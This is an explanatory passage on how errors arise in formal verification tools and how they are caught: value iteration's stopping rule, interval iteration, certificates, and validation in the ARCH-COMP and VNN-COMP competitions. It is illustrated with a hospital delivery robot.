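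MultiGain and Storm agreed on all 20 queries about long-run averages. If they had disagreed as often as the other tools did, the probability of 20 agreements would have been about 0.2%, although the queries weren't really independent because they came from only six families of models. The agreement is also more informative because MultiGain solves a linear programme and Storm uses a different method, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes than two tools that share a method.

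### Settling a contradiction

A "yes" to a multi-objective query is easy to check if the tool also outputs its policy. Anyone can then calculate the values under that policy, as for the robot that took the corridor with probability 0.65.

A "no" needs a different kind of evidence, and a weighted sum of the objectives can provide it. In the four-state model, the basement uses 12 Wh and has a collision probability of 0.0002, while the corridor uses 8 Wh and has a collision probability of 0.0014. Both routes, and therefore every mixture of them, satisfy:

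> 3 × energy + 10,000 × collision probability = 38

If the operator allowed only 9 Wh and the insurer only 0.001, this sum could be at most 27 + 10 = 37, so no policy could meet both limits. A hospital can confirm this without knowing how the tool searched.

According to *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, earlier researchers developed certificates for several reachability objectives or several long-run averages. Those certificates apply only to some MDPs and have no formally verified checker. They also don't cover total rewards, so they could have settled only some of the 12 contradictions.

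### Why value iteration can stop too early

The simplest version of value iteration, the three tools' default method, has a flaw that a very small Markov chain can expose. Suppose the robot is waiting for a lift. Each step of the model lasts one millisecond and uses 0.00001 Wh, which corresponds to 36 watts. At each step, the lift arrives with probability one in a million. The expected energy e until it arrives satisfies:

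> e = 0.00001 + 0.999999e

The solution is 10 Wh, so the robot fails the operator's limit of 9.5 Wh.

Value iteration approximates the solution to this equation by starting with the estimate 0 and repeatedly putting the latest estimate into the right-hand side. After n rounds the estimate is 10 × (1 − 0.999999ⁿ), the expected energy used in the first n milliseconds. The estimate approaches 10 but never reaches it, so the tool needs a rule for when to stop. Tools commonly stop once a round changes the estimate by less than a threshold such as 0.000001.

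In this example, the tool stops after about 2.3 million rounds, when the estimate is 9 Wh, and reports that the robot meets the limit. Each further round would have added less than a millionth of a watt-hour, but millions of them would have added another 1 Wh in total. Some tools instead compare the change with the size of the estimate. With the same threshold, they stop even earlier, at about 5 Wh.

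The error comes from the algorithm, since a bug-free program with unlimited precision would stop at the same point. The insurer's requirement is unaffected because it covers exactly 1,000 steps, so the tool runs 1,000 rounds and needs no test for when to stop.

### Approaching the answer from both sides

Interval iteration fixes the stopping rule by running a second sequence from above. Suppose the expected energy is known not to exceed 20 Wh. The second sequence starts there and uses the same equation. When the lower sequence reaches 9 Wh, the upper one has fallen to 11 Wh. The operator's limit of 9.5 Wh lies between them, so the tool can't answer yet. After about 3 million rounds, the lower sequence passes the limit and the tool correctly answers "no". If the operator wanted the energy itself to within a millionth of a watt-hour, the tool would need about 17 million rounds.

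In an MDP, the upper sequence can get stuck above the true probability. Suppose the robot can move back and forth between its dock and a corridor forever, and the tool is calculating the highest probability of reaching a ward. The upper sequence starts at 1 everywhere. The dock and the corridor then each keep the value 1 because the robot can move from either one to the other, even if the true probability is 0.7. Interval iteration therefore first merges each such group of states, called an end component, into a single state.

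Rounding can still make the bounds wrong. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round each result to the nearest one. Rounding a lower bound up may put it above the true value. Rounding the lower sequence down and the upper sequence up at every operation keeps the bounds correct, but the sequences may then approach each other more slowly or never get close enough to stop.

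In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025), Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues used Isabelle to verify interval iteration from the mathematical definition of an MDP down to code in LLVM, a low-level language close to machine code. The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic and the direction of rounding. This removed much of the remaining room for error, though users still have to trust the compiler that turns LLVM code into machine instructions. In their experiments, the program was competitive with the best existing tools, so verification need not make a tool impractically slow.

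### How a certificate exposes a wrong answer

Developers who don't want to verify a whole tool can have it output a certificate with each answer for a checker to test. For an upper bound on expected energy, *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* uses a list with one number per state. The checker substitutes these numbers into the right-hand side of the equations once. If no number increases and a second condition about reaching the goal holds, every number is a correct upper bound.

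Value iteration from 0 starts below the numbers in the certificate. A larger estimate on the right-hand side never gives a smaller result, so the estimates stay below these numbers in every round. The estimates approach the least solution of the equations, so that solution can't exceed the numbers either. The second condition ensures that this solution is the expected energy.

The wrong answer for the lift, 9 Wh, fails the test because putting 9 into the right-hand side gives 0.00001 + 0.999999 × 9 = 9.000001, which is higher than 9. 10.1 passes because it gives 10.0999999, which is lower than 10.1. No number below 10 can pass, so a tool that stopped at 9 Wh can't produce a certificate for the operator's limit.

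The second condition deals with robots that never arrive. Suppose a robot is stuck and has switched itself off. A bound of 0 meets the first condition, because the robot uses nothing and stays where it is. But if a missed delivery counts as infinite, the correct value is infinite. The certificate also gives each state a rank, which is 0 at the goal. In a Markov chain, every other state with a finite bound needs a finite rank at least one higher than the lowest rank among its possible next states. A stuck robot's only next state is its current one, so its rank would have to be at least one higher than itself. No finite rank can meet this requirement, so the checker rejects the certificate.

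The checker uses exact fractions, so it does no rounding. But ordinary rounding in the verifier often breaks the inequality that the certificate needs. Rounding in the safe direction produced valid certificates in significantly more cases. Another technique replaces each new estimate with a weighted average of the old and new ones, which makes the estimates move steadily in one direction, but more slowly.

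The researchers added certificates to Storm and used them to certify reference results in a public benchmark collection, the first time anyone had formally certified them. The checks also exposed programming mistakes while the researchers were writing the new code for Storm. A certificate check can catch errors in the algorithm, the arithmetic or the typing of the program, because the resulting numbers fail the same test in each case.

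### Rerunning reported violations

The safety engineer's requirement is in STL, and much of the evidence about STL tools concerns falsifiers. A falsifier uses simulations to search for an input signal that makes a system violate a formula. The yearly competition ARCH-COMP compares falsifiers on models such as a car's automatic transmission.

*ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year in which the organisers collected the falsifying signals and reran them in a separate program, the validator. The validator confirmed most of the reported violations, but there were exceptions. On three formulas about the speed of a car at low engine revs, the tool FalCAuN reported 172 violations, of which the validator confirmed only 12. FalCAuN evaluates formulas on a simplified discrete model that it learns from simulations. The unconfirmed signals violated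 the formulas on that model but narrowly satisfied them on the original.

Ernst and colleagues traced many of the problems to a cause:

| What happened | Kind of fault |
| --- | --- |
| FalCAuN evaluated formulas on a discrete model | semantics |
| The team behind the tool Breach made a mistake when copying a formula | configuration |
| The validator had the wrong time and input bounds for one formula, so it rejected correct results | configuration |
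| A shared file gave the maximum brake input as 350 instead of 325 | configuration |
| The validator and the tools filled in signals differently between the listed points | configuration |
| Results from two versions of the simulation software differed by 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁴ | probably arithmetic |

Some violations that the falsify tool reported for a fuel controller didn't reproduce, and the people checking them ran out of time to find out why. The controller model is hard to simulate accurately, so small numerical differences may have been the cause.

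Numerical differences were so common that the organisers let the validator confirm violations even when the signal missed by a small margin, such as 1.2 for a speed limit of 120. If a hospital adopted this practice, a "confirmed" approach to within half a metre might actually have stopped just outside that distance.

Later competitions kept the validation and had some of the same problems. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes test signals that the validator rejected because the throttle was at exactly 61.2 degrees, when the rules required it to be lower. The real values were slightly lower, but the file format had rounded them, so the team's result and the validator's were each correct for the values used.

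On a second model, in which a neural network controls a floating magnet, the validator rejected several signals that people found valid when they inspected them by hand. The validator's developer had not joined that year's competition, and nobody had time to find the cause. The organisers counted the results as correct.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) again lists results that the validator couldn't confirm because of rounded files and FalCAuN's discrete time. It also lists five synthetic models as unsupported by the validator, although the 2025 report described them as already supported. In both years, the organisers planned to check the validator itself for bugs. An independent check is evidently useful, but someone has to maintain it, and the hospital would have to budget for that as well as for the verifiers.

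Most of the faults that Ernst and colleagues explained were in the set-up around the tools rather than in the algorithms. The hospital's staff will have to do that set-up, so they could make similar mistakes. The competition also tests only whether tools can find violations. A falsifier that finds no violation hasn't shown that none exists, so these results don't measure how often tools wrongly declare a system safe.

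### Neural network verifiers

If the robot's policy is a neural network, the parties need a tool that can answer "yes" for a whole range of inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 such tools. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. On the main set of benchmarks, eight of the 13 had at least one incorrect result:

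| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate is an early prototype, so its results reveal little about mature tools. NeuralSAT and nnenum are established verifiers, and about 3% to 4% of their scored answers were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result in more than 3,000. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning they had an AI system write the code. The tables don't separate coding mistakes from problems with arithmetic or missing files.

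These figures can miss wrong "yes" answers because the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool claims that a property holds and another claims a violation, the second tool must produce a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, a wrong "yes" counts as correct.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks known to have counterexamples. Each network was trained to violate its requirement on certain inputs that standard search methods fail to find. A verifier that declares such a network safe must be wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Its networks are relatively small, so it may miss errors that appear only in larger ones.

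The α,β-CROWN team then proposed a set of such problems for the competition itself, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The finding about Marabou matters for the car in a crosswind because the Agda proof that the car stays on the road relies on Marabou's answer without rechecking it.

### Real numbers and stored numbers

Many neural network verifiers calculate with exact real numbers, but the network in the robot uses floating-point numbers, so its results can depend on the order of operations. Near 100 million, the numbers that a common 32-bit format can store are 8 apart. A computer using this format that calculates (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 0.5 gets 0.5. If it first adds 0.5 to −100,000,000, rounding removes the 0.5 and the result is 0. Two chips that add the same network's signals in different orders can therefore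 produce different outputs.

In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that fell outside the requirement's limits by up to a small tolerance. Loosening the limits changed the question, so one tool could prove that no counterexample existed within the exact limits, another could find one just outside them, and the organisers could count both answers as correct.

Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for 2026. The input of a counterexample must now satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses its limits by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't treat the counterexample as proof that another tool's "yes" was wrong. They acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the standard program also rounds and borderline cases could come out differently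 elsewhere.

The practical solution for the hospital is to verify a stricter requirement than it needs. The car in the crosswind had no margin for rounding error, because its three allowances of 1.25, 0.75 and 1 metre add up to exactly the 3 metres between the centre line and the edge. If Marabou verified a limit of 1.24 metres instead of 1.25, there would be a centimetre left for rounding error. The engineers would still need to show that rounding error on the car's own chip can't exceed that margin, but this should be much easier than analysing every operation exactly.

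### Bugs next to verified code

Even a correct proof covers only part of a working system. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that their developers had proved correct. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, so it is easy to get wrong and a natural target for verification.

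Reading and testing the code revealed 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. This suggests that verification works where it applies, and that a hospital should spend its testing budget on the parts that proofs don't cover. Suppose the developers prove that the robot brakes in time whenever the measured distance falls below 2 metres. If an unverified sensor driver keeps repeating the last reading after a cable comes loose, the robot can drive into someone without violating anything they proved.

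The study covers only three systems, so the proportions may not carry over to robots. The researchers also found these bugs by searching for them, so the count is a minimum.

### What each remedy catches

The competitions and studies suggest several ways to catch errors:

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run a second tool | mistakes that the two tools don't share | mistakes in a common method or library |
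| Replay the counterexample | a wrong "no", whatever caused it | a wrong "yes" |
| Test the tool on problems with known answers | a tendency to give wrong answers on such problems | errors that only the hospital's model triggers |
| Check a certificate with a verified checker | a wrong answer to this query, from code, algorithm or arithmetic | a wrong model or formula |
| Use a verified verifier | the same errors, before anyone runs the tool | a wrong model or formula, and faults in the compiler or surrounding code |

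Running a second tool is the easiest remedy when the parties already share a model format. It can also reveal errors in the tools, as the comparison with Tamarin did for ProVerif. But a contradiction doesn't show where the error is, and the 12 unresolved queries show how hard it can be to find. Two tools can also agree on a wrong answer. If both used value iteration with the simple stopping rule, both would report that the lift uses 9 Wh.

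Replaying a counterexample is more conclusive, although in borderline cases the result still depends on rounding. For a "yes" answer, certificates give the best protection for the effort involved, because the hospital has to trust only a small checker, not the verifier. Certificates aren't available for every kind of requirement. The competition doesn't yet require them from neural network verifiers, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

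All of these remedies start from the formula, so none can detect that everyone has misunderstood the requirement. Suppose the operator, who pays the electricity bill, wants to limit the energy the robot draws from the socket to 9.5 Wh, but the analyst assumes the limit refers to the battery. A delivery uses 9.4 Wh from the battery, but if the charger wastes a tenth of what it draws, the socket supplies about 10.4 Wh. Storm and PRISM would both return 9.4 Wh, and a verified checker would accept the certificate, even though the energy drawn from the socket exceeds the operator's limit.

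Having two people write the formula separately can help catch mistakes, provided that they interpret the requirement differently. In the 2021 competition, the validator's wrong bounds came from an earlier set-up of FalStar, the tool that also contained the validator, so the two agreed. The mistake came to light because other teams had used the right bounds and the validator rejected their results. But if the operator's request mentions only "energy per delivery", two analysts may both assume it means energy drawn from the battery. An electricity meter on the charger would show within a day how that differs from the energy the charger draws.
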